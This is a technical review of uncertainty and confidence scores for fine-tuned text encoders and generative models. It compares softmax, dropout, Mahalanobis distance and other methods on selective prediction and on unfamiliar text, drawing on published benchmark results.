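Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalization has the lowest average in four of the six columns and is a close second to the ensemble in the other two. It needs only one pass through the network. Its one-standard-deviation range lies entirely below that of softmax in five columns. The same is true of the ensemble in two columns, both on SST-2, and of neither form of dropout in any column.

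Full dropout may still be useful despite the overlapping ranges, because its average beats that of softmax in all six columns, by 13% to 36%. Some of the spread comes from the classifiers, since a run that produces a worse classifier raises the area for every score. The published averages don't show how often dropout beat softmax within the same run, which a developer with one trained model would want to know. Last-layer dropout, which takes less computation, more clearly offers little benefit over softmax, because its averages are within 7% of softmax in every column and worse in one.

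The gain seems to come from the distance rather than the normalization. When Vazhentsev and colleagues added normalization alone to ELECTRA on CoLA, softmax confidence got much worse, with the area rising from 49.5 to 81.3. But they chose some settings for their two new methods, the normalized distance and the varied last-layer dropout, to minimize the area on held-out data. Softmax response has no such settings, so the comparison somewhat favors the new methods.

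They also tried penalizing the model during training for being more confident about a wrong answer than about a right one in the same batch. Softmax response needs no extra computation after this training. With ELECTRA, the penalty lowered the area from 22.3 to 14.6 on MRPC but raised it from 49.5 to 57.0 on CoLA.

The methods ranked differently when the models labeled names, such as those of people and places, one token at a time. With ELECTRA, the ensemble lowered the area from 6.1 to 4.2, dropout made almost no difference, and the normalized Mahalanobis distance raised it to 7.2.

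A later study found a similar order of methods on CoLA. Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, measured how much BERT's accuracy rises as more of its least certain answers are withheld. Ranking the answers by softmax scores gave 55% of the gain that a perfect ranking would give, compared with 57% for dropout and 67% for Mahalanobis distance.

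Kostenok and colleagues' own method reached 79%. It treats BERT's attention as a network of links between tokens and records how features such as loops and connected groups appear and disappear as the weakest links are removed. A small second model turns these records into a confidence score. The paper gives only one figure per method, so the spread between runs is unknown. But the method also came first on Italian and Russian sentences and on detecting text written by GPT-2.

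### Softmax against last-layer dropout

The strongest case for plain softmax comes from *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022), which compared it with Monte Carlo dropout on five datasets: newsgroup topics, two sets of long reviews, SST-2, and sentences from Wikipedia that may need a citation. A small convolutional network classified the texts using word vectors from BERT. Monte Carlo dropout used 50 passes, with dropout only in the last layer.

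On newsgroup topics, the classifier had a macro F1 of 0.86. Removing the least certain 20% of texts raised it to 0.95 with softmax and 0.92 with averaged dropout. With 20% removed, softmax also gave a higher F1 on the other four datasets, but by less than 0.01 each time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also lower on four of the five datasets.

Holm and colleagues report that dropout takes at least ten times as long as softmax. In their timings, it took 12 times as long on Amazon reviews and about 270 times as long on SST-2. However, softmax took 0.4 seconds for more than 50,000 Amazon reviews, which is too fast to include running BERT itself. Both methods need to run BERT once, so the true slowdown from last-layer dropout is much smaller than these ratios.

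The study provides little evidence about dropout in every layer, which Holm and colleagues acknowledge may estimate uncertainty better. Their result matches the table above, where last-layer dropout was also about as good as softmax. Their classifier did poorly on SST-2, with a macro F1 of 0.74, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned BERT classifies over 90% of those sentences correctly.

Adding random noise to BERT's vectors for the newsgroup texts made softmax highly overconfident, but dropout was much less so. Softmax may therefore be adequate only while the classifier is doing well. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) found the same pattern in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, which classified sentences as simple or complex in several languages. Softmax was competitive on familiar text in languages with plenty of data and less reliable elsewhere, while dropout did well throughout.

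If the only aim is better calibration, temperature scaling is a better choice than dropout. In *UAT-LITE* (2026), ten dropout passes lowered the ECE of a BERT model on three tasks, but temperature scaling lowered it much further.

### SUE on easy and very hard tasks

Ficsor and Berend tested SUE, which learns patterns that accompany wrong answers, on six datasets. Three were fairly easy sets of tweets and comments, mostly about toxicity, and the models classified 88% to 98% of the texts correctly. The other three came from ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. The models were right 35% to 40% of the time on these, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels.

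Ficsor and Berend measured the excess area, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus that of a perfect ranking. For comparison, if a model has accuracy a, a random ranking has an error rate of 1 − a at every coverage, so its area is 1 − a. A perfect ranking has an area of 1 − a + a ln a, so the excess for a random ranking is −a ln a. With an accuracy of 39%, that is 0.367, or 36.7 after multiplying by 100, as they do.

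The table shows their results for the smaller BERT, plus values for a random ranking calculated from this formula. Lower values are better, and the dropout column again uses the averaged maximum probability.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Random ranking | Softmax | Dropout | Mahalanobis | SUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 97% | 3.0 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Twitter | 90% | 9.5 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 4.00 | 1.95 |
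| Jigsaw | 93% | 6.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 5.91 | 0.40 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39% | 36.7 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 29.6 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 40% | 36.7 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 43.7 | 31.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 38% | 36.8 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 44.6 | 32.8 |

On the three easier datasets, ranking by softmax score gives an excess area 80% to 90% lower than a random ranking does. Dropout does slightly better than softmax on all three, and SUE beats both on Jigsaw. Across the three models (two sizes of BERT and one of RoBERTa), SUE has the lowest excess area in 11 of 18 comparisons, including all three on Jigsaw and eight of the nine on ANLI. Dropout has the lowest in every comparison on ParaDetox and in two of the three on Twitter.

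On ANLI, softmax and dropout do no better than a random ranking of the answers. SUE clearly beats a random ranking with the smaller BERT, and in two of three rounds with the larger one. With RoBERTa it scored 35.7, 39.3 and 40.0, which is no real improvement on chance. Its standard deviation over RoBERTa runs was 10.8 on round 1, so one run could do well and the next badly. Ficsor and Berend conclude that SUE is particularly suited to tasks where the model is often wrong. SUE does have an advantage there, but a classifier that is right 39% of the time when choosing among three answers is unfit for use with any of these scores.

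SUE's extra labelled texts may explain some of its success, since examples of real mistakes can reveal a pattern that does not show up in the classifier's own probabilities.

The results for BALD fit the earlier example of the disputed comment. On Twitter, the smaller BERT's excess area was 2.06 with BALD and 1.73 with the averaged maximum probability. But Vazhentsev and colleagues found little difference between the two scores on their tasks.

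The two studies disagree more sharply about Mahalanobis distance. It was among the best scores for ELECTRA and DeBERTa, but Ficsor and Berend found it the worst, and on Jigsaw it was hardly better than a random ranking. Even on CoLA, which both studies tested, they found that its excess area was twice that of softmax. They used the larger BERT for that test, and the choice of model or layer may contribute to the disagreement, but neither group investigated the cause.

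Ficsor and Berend's results on MRPC need more caution. The test set had only 245 sentence pairs, so the results depend on about 29 mistakes. Softmax had an excess area of 17.0, worse than the 11.3 of a random ranking, although the model was 88% accurate. Vazhentsev and colleagues, however, found softmax far better than chance on the same task.

Some apparent mistakes are probably errors in the labels, which no uncertainty score can be expected to predict. Ficsor and Berend read the ParaDetox texts that the model got wrong even though the SUE score indicated confidence, and found one sentence twice in nearly the same form. The version with "generation" was labeled neutral, and the version with "gen" was labeled toxic.

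### Confident mistakes in program code

Confident mistakes are the most dangerous ones in selective prediction, because the system acts on them without human review. Rathnasuriya and Yang studied them in models that classify program code (*Beyond Confidence*, October 2026). They tested three encoder models, including CodeBERT, and four generative models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models were right 60% to 64% of the time when finding security vulnerabilities in functions from two open-source projects, and 76% to 85% of the time when predicting what kind of defect, if any, a program had.

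Rathnasuriya and Yang argue that these models rely on surface cues, such as familiar names and layout, and can miss how distant parts of a program interact. For example, a function might check the length of its input before copying it but allow one character too many. It would look almost exactly like a safe function, so the model could label it safe with high confidence. This explanation is plausible, but Rathnasuriya and Yang did not test it, for instance by changing how a function looks without changing what it does.

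If a surface cue is strong enough, running the model repeatedly won't reveal its mistakes, because every pass can rely on the same cue. *SECURE-AI* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model that classifies cough recordings. With 20 dropout passes, the entropy of the averaged prediction was lower for wrong answers (0.451) than for right ones (0.571). Keeping only the half of the answers with the least uncertainty lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. The comparison with text is indirect, but any classifier that makes consistent mistakes can have the same problem.

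Calibration does not solve the problem either. Rathnasuriya and Yang corrected CodeBERT's entropy scores on the vulnerability task with isotonic regression, which maps scores to observed accuracy using a step function that never decreases. The ECE fell from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the average accuracy over all rejection rates stayed near 0.754 because the correction barely changed the order of the answers. A random ranking would give about 0.63 and a perfect one about 0.92, so the scores achieved roughly 40% of the possible improvement over a random ranking both before and after the correction.

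In an even starker example, from the defect task, someone who looked only at ECE would choose the worse ranking. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of CodeBERT's mutual information scores from 72% to a nearly perfect 0.1%. Yet across the seven models, the average accuracy with these scores was 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for the stronger confidence scores.

The staircase can also erase useful differences between scores. If it replaces every score between 0.80 and 0.90 with 0.85, a system with a threshold of 0.85 has to accept all of those answers, reject them all, or choose among them arbitrarily. Before the correction, the system could have accepted the more confident ones first.

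Training for calibration has the same weakness in generative models. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found that rewarding a model for a low area under the risk-coverage curve gave better selective prediction than rewarding it for calibration.

### What the extra computation buys

Dropout in all layers made BERT about eight times slower in Liu and colleagues' timings. On Ficsor and Berend's three easier datasets, it reduced the smaller BERT's excess area by 6% to 19% compared with softmax. This is equivalent to lowering the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by about 0.1 percentage points. With the larger BERT on Twitter, dropout was slightly worse than softmax.

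The gain was larger on MRPC, where Vazhentsev and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a combined system in which people correctly label the 20% of sentence pairs that the model is least sure about. For every 1,000 pairs, their median results with ELECTRA leave this many mistakes:

| How the system chooses 200 of 1,000 pairs for people | Mistakes left |
|---|---|
| At random | 93 |
| Softmax response | 53 |
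| Mahalanobis with spectral normalization | 48 |
| Ensemble of five | 44 |
| Dropout, all layers | 40 |

Softmax avoids 40 of the 93 mistakes that a random choice would leave, and dropout avoids another 13. The real test set had only about 400 pairs, so those 13 correspond to about five actual mistakes. The dropout and Mahalanobis models were also trained with extra penalties, which may explain part of their lead over plain softmax.

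To get down to 40 mistakes with softmax, the system would have to send people more than 20% but less than 40% of the pairs. Even an extra 1% of the pairs would mean 10,000 more reviews per million. Running an encoder eight times as long would add at most a few hundred dollars per million texts at the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured. So dropout is likely to pay for itself wherever people check the uncertain cases, if its advantage holds on the operator's own texts. Softmax is the more sensible starting point where nobody checks those cases or where answers must arrive within milliseconds.

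## Do the scores fall on unfamiliar text?

On some unfamiliar texts an encoder's confidence drops sharply, and on others it barely moves. The difference depends on what makes the text unfamiliar. A help desk that sorts messages into technical, billing and spam might meet three kinds:

- A new source or topic with the same labels. The company starts accepting messages through social media, and customers report the usual login problems in slang and abbreviations.
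- A class never seen in training. Somebody writes to ask for a job, which is not a technical problem, a billing question or spam.
- Text written to mislead. A spammer writes "I can't log in" and adds a link to a fake account page.

Most of this division comes from Arora, Huang and He's *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), which calls a new source "background shift" and a new class "semantic shift". The two can occur together.

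### Early results with pre-trained encoders

The first tests of pre-trained encoders under such shifts were encouraging. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each model on a second, harder dataset for the same task. They ran the same tests on older networks, including ESIM. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar and unfamiliar data.

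| Task | Familiar → unfamiliar data | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | SNLI → MNLI | 1.3% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 7.0% | 1.9% → 3.6% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Quora → Twitter | 3.7% → 8.4% | 2.7% → 8.5% | 2.3% → 9.6% |
| How does a described scene continue? | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 7.0% → 19.6% | 2.5% → 12.6% | 1.8% → 11.9% |

The encoders were clearly better calibrated than ESIM on two of the three unfamiliar datasets and slightly worse on the Twitter data. But in nearly every case, their expected calibration error (ECE) was at least twice as high on unfamiliar text as on familiar text.

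The gap between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE, so the figures also give a minimum for how far confidence fell. BERT chose the right continuation 79.4% of the time on SWAG and 34.5% on HellaSWAG, where guessing gives 25%. Its average confidence was therefore at least 76.9% on SWAG and at most 47.1% on HellaSWAG. That is a fall of at least 29 points, while accuracy fell by 45.

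Temperature scaling did little to reduce this gap. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, and a developer who has labelled examples only from SWAG can't find the second value. Desai and Durrett had more success with label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct label a probability of 90% instead of 100% and to share the rest among the other labels. This makes the model less confident about everything, so it helps only where the model was too confident before. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%.

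Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether confidence can separate familiar from unfamiliar text. They trained classifiers on film reviews from SST-2, then gave them texts from five other collections, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The average AUROC was 0.881 for the smaller BERT and 0.887 for RoBERTa. Seven older models without this kind of pre-training scored between 0.49 and 0.73. When a film review was paired with a newsgroup post, one of these older models, which only counted words, was more confident about the newsgroup post roughly 83% of the time.

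An AUROC of 0.88 still means many false alarms. An operator using BERT to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts would also have flagged 33% of the ordinary film reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues called detection with these models "still far from perfect".

Their test was also easy, since a newsgroup post about motorcycles has little in common with a film review. Arora and colleagues left such pairs out of their study because users usually know what a system is for. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) also raised early doubts about robustness in general. It compared ten models and found that pre-trained transformers coped worse with noisy data than older models did.

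### New sources

Even a perfect classifier would not lower its confidence on every new source. Arora and colleagues explain why by splitting a text into two parts: cues s that depend on the class, such as "beautifully acted", and background b that doesn't, such as whether the text is about a film or a book. If the two are independent, the probability of class k is

p(k | s, b) = p(s | k) p(b) p(k) / Σ_j p(s | j) p(b) p(j) = p(s | k) p(k) / Σ_j p(s | j) p(j)

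The background term p(b) appears in every part of the fraction, so it cancels. A book review and a film review with the same words of praise therefore get the same confidence, no matter how rare book reviews were in training.

Arora and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa's confidence falls on unfamiliar text, using twelve pairs of datasets. They compared its confidence with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a generative model to predict. Their generative model was a small GPT-2 trained on the familiar texts. Four of the pairs show the pattern. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and RTE, SNLI and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another.

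| Familiar data → new source | Accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | 93.8% → 94.4% | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 84.8% → 80.4% | 0.561 | 0.757 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.2% → 88.9% | 0.859 | 0.989 |
| SNLI → RTE | 90.1% → 67.5% | 0.787 | 0.946 |

Perplexity separated the sources better than confidence did in eleven of the twelve pairs. But RoBERTa classified Yelp reviews slightly better than the film reviews it had trained on, so flagging every Yelp review would create unnecessary work. Confidence separated the sources better in the pairs where a warning was more useful. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.86 in the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, compared with 0.45 to 0.67 in the other seven.

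That is somewhat reassuring for an operator who cares about wrong answers rather than novelty. But the evidence covers only twelve pairs, and the size of the drop in confidence is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. RoBERTa got a third of the RTE pairs wrong, and its AUROC there was lower than on SST-2, where it got a ninth wrong.

### New classes

A text from an unknown class has no correct label among the model's options, so every confident answer is a mistake. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, give the example of an insurance client who asks to insure a hobby drone and automatically receives a car insurance proposal.

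They simulated unfamiliar text by leaving one class out of training and checking whether uncertainty rose when that class appeared in the test. They removed the topic "acquisitions" from Reuters news articles and a middle rating from two sentiment datasets. The classifier was a small convolutional network, not an encoder like BERT. They computed how strongly each score correlated with whether a text belonged to the missing class. Ignoring the sign, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

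On the Reuters articles, the entropy of a single ordinary prediction had a correlation of 0.64. The entropy of the average of ten dropout passes had a correlation of 0.57, and the variance between the passes had one close to zero. The correlation for variance rose to 0.46 in a version of the network that also learned to estimate data uncertainty. On the sentiment datasets all correlations were below 0.17, which is unsurprising because a neutral message lies between two classes that the model knows.

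Van Landeghem and colleagues conclude that dropout-based scores underestimate uncertainty on new classes. Leaving dropout on after training raised the network's average confidence on the Reuters test articles from 90% to 94%. Dropout was still useful during training, since the correlation for entropy was only 0.34 without it.

Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) followed this with a larger benchmark in *IEEE Access* that also covers classification across domains. *Uncertainty Methods*, Van Landeghem's notes on the techniques in the benchmark, attributes the underestimation to two causes. The first is that the approximation behind Monte Carlo dropout is known to give variances that are too small. The second is that developers usually fix the share of units to switch off in advance, and this share largely determines how much the passes can differ. A variant called Concrete Dropout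 learns the share during training.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative test of new classes for encoders, in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight datasets, four with new classes and four with new sources. They then set each threshold so that 95% of familiar texts passed, and measured the share of unfamiliar texts that also passed. A lower share is better, and a random score would let 95% through. "Mahalanobis" is the distance from a text's RoBERTa vector to the nearest class center, measured before or after fine-tuning.

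| Unfamiliar texts | Softmax | Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class: assistant requests (CLINC) | 19% | 12% | 73% |
| New class: assistant requests (ROSTD) | 51% | 1% | 31% |
| New class: news (News Category) | 72% | 58% | 90% |
| New class: news (AGNews) | 85% | 64% | 88% |
| New source: SST-2 → longer film reviews | 91% | 91% | 0% |
| New source: longer film reviews → SST-2 | 79% | 48% | 2% |
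| New source: toxic tweets → Wikipedia comments | 90% | 88% | 44% |
| New source: Wikipedia comments → toxic tweets | 96% | 96% | 74% |

Softmax confidence works far better on CLINC than on any of the other datasets. Much of the favorable evidence about BERT on unfamiliar text, including the large gains from ensembles and SNGP, comes from CLINC, so it probably overstates how well these methods work elsewhere. Softmax confidence failed to flag 72% and 85% of news articles from unknown categories. A plausible reason is that news categories overlap. An article on a football club's finances resembles both business and sport, so some of its words will be familiar to a model trained on only one of those categories.

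Running more models did little to keep unfamiliar texts from passing the softmax threshold. With five separately fine-tuned models, the average share that passed fell from 57% to 49% for new classes and stayed at 88% to 89% for new sources. Five dropout passes lowered the share by only one point for new classes and three points for new sources.

### What fine-tuning removes

The last two columns of the table show that fine-tuning makes distance much better at finding new classes but much worse at finding new sources. For example, RoBERTa's vectors separate short and long film reviews almost perfectly before fine-tuning, but afterwards 91% of the long reviews are classified as familiar.

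Chen and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The long reviews average 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so length alone would tell them apart, but length doesn't help to decide whether a review is positive. To test the idea, they saved copies of the model at several points during fine-tuning and checked how well a simple classifier could recover two properties from each copy's vectors: sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at its task, while both properties became harder to recover and detection of long reviews got worse.

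Training methods that preserve more of the original vectors helped somewhat, which supports the explanation. The best of them cut the share of new-source texts that passed from 81% to 60%, but raised the share of new-class texts that passed from 34% to 42%. The vectors from before fine-tuning are not a safe solution either, since 61% of new-source texts passed with BERT, compared with 30% with RoBERTa.

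### When more training data makes the scores worse

In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) found a case where collecting more data, the standard advice for reducing model uncertainty, seemed to backfire. They trained models on English requests to a digital assistant, Danish news (to find names) and Finnish text (to label parts of speech), using three sizes of each dataset. For unfamiliar text, they used requests outside the assistant's services, Danish tweets, and a mix of Finnish hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry.

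They compared BERT models with LSTMs that had no pre-training. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. Besides the AUROC, they measured Kendall's τ, which compares the ranking of tokens by uncertainty with their ranking by prediction loss. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the Danish results with the largest training set, using the best score for each model and measure. DDU fits a statistical model to BERT's vectors, much as Mahalanobis distance does.

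| Model | AUROC, tweets against news | τ on news | τ on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BERT with dropout | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| BERT with DDU | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The BERT models distinguished tweets from news far better than the LSTMs did. Within the tweets, however, the BERT models' uncertainty was poor at predicting which tokens they got wrong, while the LSTMs' uncertainty predicted errors about as well as it did on news. A system built on such a BERT model might therefore correctly identify a text as a tweet but flag the wrong words for review.

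More training data widened this split. On Danish tweets, the models trained on the least data had the highest values of τ, but AUROC and task performance improved as data was added. Ulmer and colleagues saw the drop in τ most clearly in Danish, where the unfamiliar test set had just 109 sentences.

Ulmer and colleagues suspect that longer fine-tuning makes BERT forget features that would otherwise raise its uncertainty. This resembles the forgetting that Chen and colleagues later measured, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If BERT were forgetting what distinguishes tweets from news, its AUROC should also have fallen with more data. The cause is still unknown, but part of the effect may come from the measure, because most words in a news text aren't part of a name, and τ counts these easy tokens along with the difficult ones.

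AUROC can be high even when a model has not learned its task. An SNGP version of BERT failed to learn the Danish task and labelled only 22% of the tokens correctly. It still separated tweets from news with an AUROC of 0.86, as well as the working models did.

### Text written to mislead

Misleading text keeps the cues that a model relies on but changes the correct answer. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the two sentences use the same words. In the data used to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence often does follow when the pair shares most of its words. A model may therefore learn to count shared words and answer "follows" with high confidence.

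Arora and colleagues tested RoBERTa on HANS, a collection of such pairs. Using the model's confidence to tell them from ordinary pairs gave an AUROC of 0.55. Six other sets were built by simple rules, such as adding "and true is true" or introducing a spelling error. The AUROC was 0.76 on the set for numerical reasoning and between 0.52 and 0.62 on the other five. It was 0.64 on film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse their meaning.

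Perplexity detected HANS almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, because HANS sentences follow unusual templates. It did worse than chance on the six rule-based sets, scoring as low as 0.045. Many of these texts repeat words, and repetition is easy for a generative model to predict. Anyone who knew that an operator screens for perplexity could exploit this by repeating phrases.

A simple word-counting classifier trained on examples of each rule-based set reached an AUROC of at least 0.97, but only 0.78 for the edited reviews. Training a detector on known tricks can therefore work well, but it does not protect against new ones. This matters most for chatbot safety filters, because people keep inventing new tricks.

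The same mechanism can operate when no one is trying to deceive the model. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) describes earlier work in which models that relied on keywords stayed overconfident on unfamiliar texts that contained those keywords.

### Newer encoders

Few tests show whether the confidence of newer encoders such as ModernBERT falls on unfamiliar text. One of the closest, *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026), found an ECE of 2.6% for ModernBERT and 3.2% for BERT on hospital records, but the records were of a familiar kind. Another, *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026), found that ModernBERT and DeBERTa still separated AI-written from human text well on unfamiliar test sets, but this doesn't show whether their confidence fell.

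Performance on the task can also fall sharply. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a safety classifier built on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.83 on validation data and 0.45 on the competition's test data. Such a drop is dangerous if the classifier's confidence doesn't fall too.

The scores did not fall on unfamiliar text in the most telling recent case. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) used the older RoBERTa model to detect AI-written text and tested it on 10,000 texts from ten domains absent from training. The model's confidence was 95% or higher for 99.4% of them, but only 69% of those confident answers were right. If an operator had sent every text with a confidence below 95% to a person, that person would have received about 60 texts, and roughly 3,100 wrong answers would have gone unchecked.

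### Which unfamiliar texts get through

Softmax confidence tends to fall when the cues for the known classes are missing or contradict each other, as with requests for a clearly different service, texts meant for another task, and some new sources on which accuracy drops. Confidence tends to stay high, even though a wrong answer is likely, when familiar cues are present but no longer indicate what they did in training. Examples include overlapping news categories, misleading sentence pairs and AI-written text from a new domain.

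A second score can close part of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the distances before and after fine-tuning, after putting both on the same scale:

u = ½ × [(d_before − μ_before) / σ_before + (d_after − μ_after) / σ_after]

Here d is a text's Mahalanobis distance, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that distance on familiar texts. A long film review might lie six standard deviations from the average before fine-tuning and exactly at the average afterward, but its combined score of 3 would still stand out. The method needs one extra pass through the original model but no examples of unfamiliar text.

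Across the eight datasets, the share of unfamiliar texts that passed as familiar fell from 73% with softmax to 37% with the combined score. But for the model trained to find toxic Wikipedia comments, 86% of tweets still passed.

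## Are fine-tuned encoders better judges of their own answers than generative models?

Fine-tuned encoders have no general advantage over generative models. In the most direct comparison, on reports of medical-device incidents, generative models fine-tuned for the task ranked their own answers by reliability better than fine-tuned encoders did. The encoders did better than most reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Generative models given the task only in a prompt ranged from better than the encoders to much worse. The results also depend on which method researchers use to read confidence from a generative model.

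### Four ways to read a generative model's confidence

A generative model's nearest equivalent to an encoder's confidence is the probability of the tokens in its answer. If a question has four options, A to D, a developer can apply softmax to the model's logits for those four letters. The result has the same form as an encoder's class probabilities.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to get low values whether or not they are right. Suppose a help-desk model gives the one-token label "technical" a probability of 0.5. For "billing question", it gives the first token 0.45 and the second 0.9, a product of 0.405, so "technical" ranks higher. If the developer corrects for length with a geometric mean, "billing question" scores √0.405, or about 0.64, and ranks higher than "technical".

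The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison between models. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares BioMistral, a medical model, with an instruction-tuned model. When the researchers summed the logarithms of the token probabilities (equivalent to multiplying the probabilities), BioMistral had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6% to 12%, and the instruction-tuned model had one of 20% to 27%. When they averaged the logarithms instead, the instruction-tuned model was better calibrated in all six matched comparisons, although accuracy hardly changed.

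A second approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates answers, and check how much the answers agree. A third is to ask the model how confident it is. Both work without access to token probabilities, but each repeated answer requires another run of the model.

The fourth approach is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) built one that follows the path of the model's internal vector from layer to layer. One of its features is the distance between the start and end of this path divided by the path's total length. Three equal steps in one direction give 1, but if the third step reverses direction, the value is 1/3. A path that doubles back may indicate a mistake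 even when the final probability is high.

In tests on nine generative models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, this probe had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than token probability in 41 of 45 cases. The largest improvement was from 50.5 to 28.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but on one set of questions the difference was less than one point for every model. Each probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions.

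### A test on medical-device reports

*MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from medical device incident reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes. Each report has codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. The 1,154 codes are arranged in three levels, and a report has almost nine on average, partly because a report with a specific code also gets its broader parent codes. Nearly half of the codes each occur in fewer than 0.1% of the training reports.

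The training set contains 298,825 reports from 2015 to 2023, and the test set contains 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The FDA publishes new reports every quarter, so researchers can keep testing on reports that a model cannot have seen in training. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, because a single person appears to have coded each report and some codes came from manufacturers.

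With this many labels, an answer is often partly right. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of codes that the answer and the correct list share by the number that appear in either. If both lists have three codes and share two, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. They then withheld the least certain answers step by step and calculated the prediction rejection ratio (PRR):

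PRR = (average score with the model's ranking − average with a random ranking) / (average with a perfect ranking − average with a random ranking)

A PRR of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance. For models with a separate output for each code, the ranking used the entropies of those outputs. For models that write the codes as text, the table uses whichever of five token-based scores worked best.

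| Type of model | Models | PRR | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a classification layer | Ettin, 150 million to 1 billion parameters | 0.38–0.46 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Generative model with a classification layer | Llama, 1 to 8 billion | 0.46–0.52 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Generative model fine-tuned to write the codes | Llama and Ettin, 400 million to 70 billion | 0.54–0.63 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Prompted model without reasoning | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.08–0.44 |
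| Prompted reasoning model | Seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05–0.34 | 0.38–0.49 |

Choosing the best of five scores helped the generative models only a little. With entropy alone, the ones fine-tuned to write the codes had an average PRR of 0.58. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models of either kind are the most reliable choice for selective prediction. The prompted models also received ten similar training reports, with their codes, in each prompt. None of them is among the leading models today.

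Encoders and other models with a classification layer give a probability for every code, including those they leave out, so a reviewer can look for a serious injury that the model almost reported. PRR doesn't measure this advantage over generative models, which give no separate probability for a code they didn't write.

The benchmark's calibration results are harder to interpret. Ordinary ECE was below 1% for many rare codes, even though the models often missed them, because a low probability is right for nearly every report. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked only at reports where a code applies and measured how far the model's average probability fell below 1. The shortfall was at least 45% for every model, which they interpret as underconfidence. But a perfectly calibrated model can also have a shortfall. If a code applies to half of a group of reports that look alike, a probability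 of 0.5 is correct for each report, but the shortfall is 50%.

### Reasoning and stated confidence

Reasoning improved accuracy on rare codes but made models worse at ranking their answers by confidence. In the three Qwen3 models tested with and without reasoning, it lowered the PRR from 0.56 to 0.34 for the largest, from 0.54 to 0.08 for the middle one and from 0.49 to 0.21 for the smallest. GPT-5 had the highest macro F1 of the reasoning models, 0.54, but its PRR couldn't be calculated because its interface doesn't return token probabilities.

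Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that the model makes its decisions while reasoning and then writes the codes almost mechanically, so the code tokens get high probabilities even if the reasoning was poor. The uncertainty might then show up in the reasoning instead. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) averaged token entropy over the whole response, including the reasoning. This gave some indication of which answers were wrong, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across three reasoning models. Their tasks were questions with a single answer, so the same score may not work on the medical-device reports.

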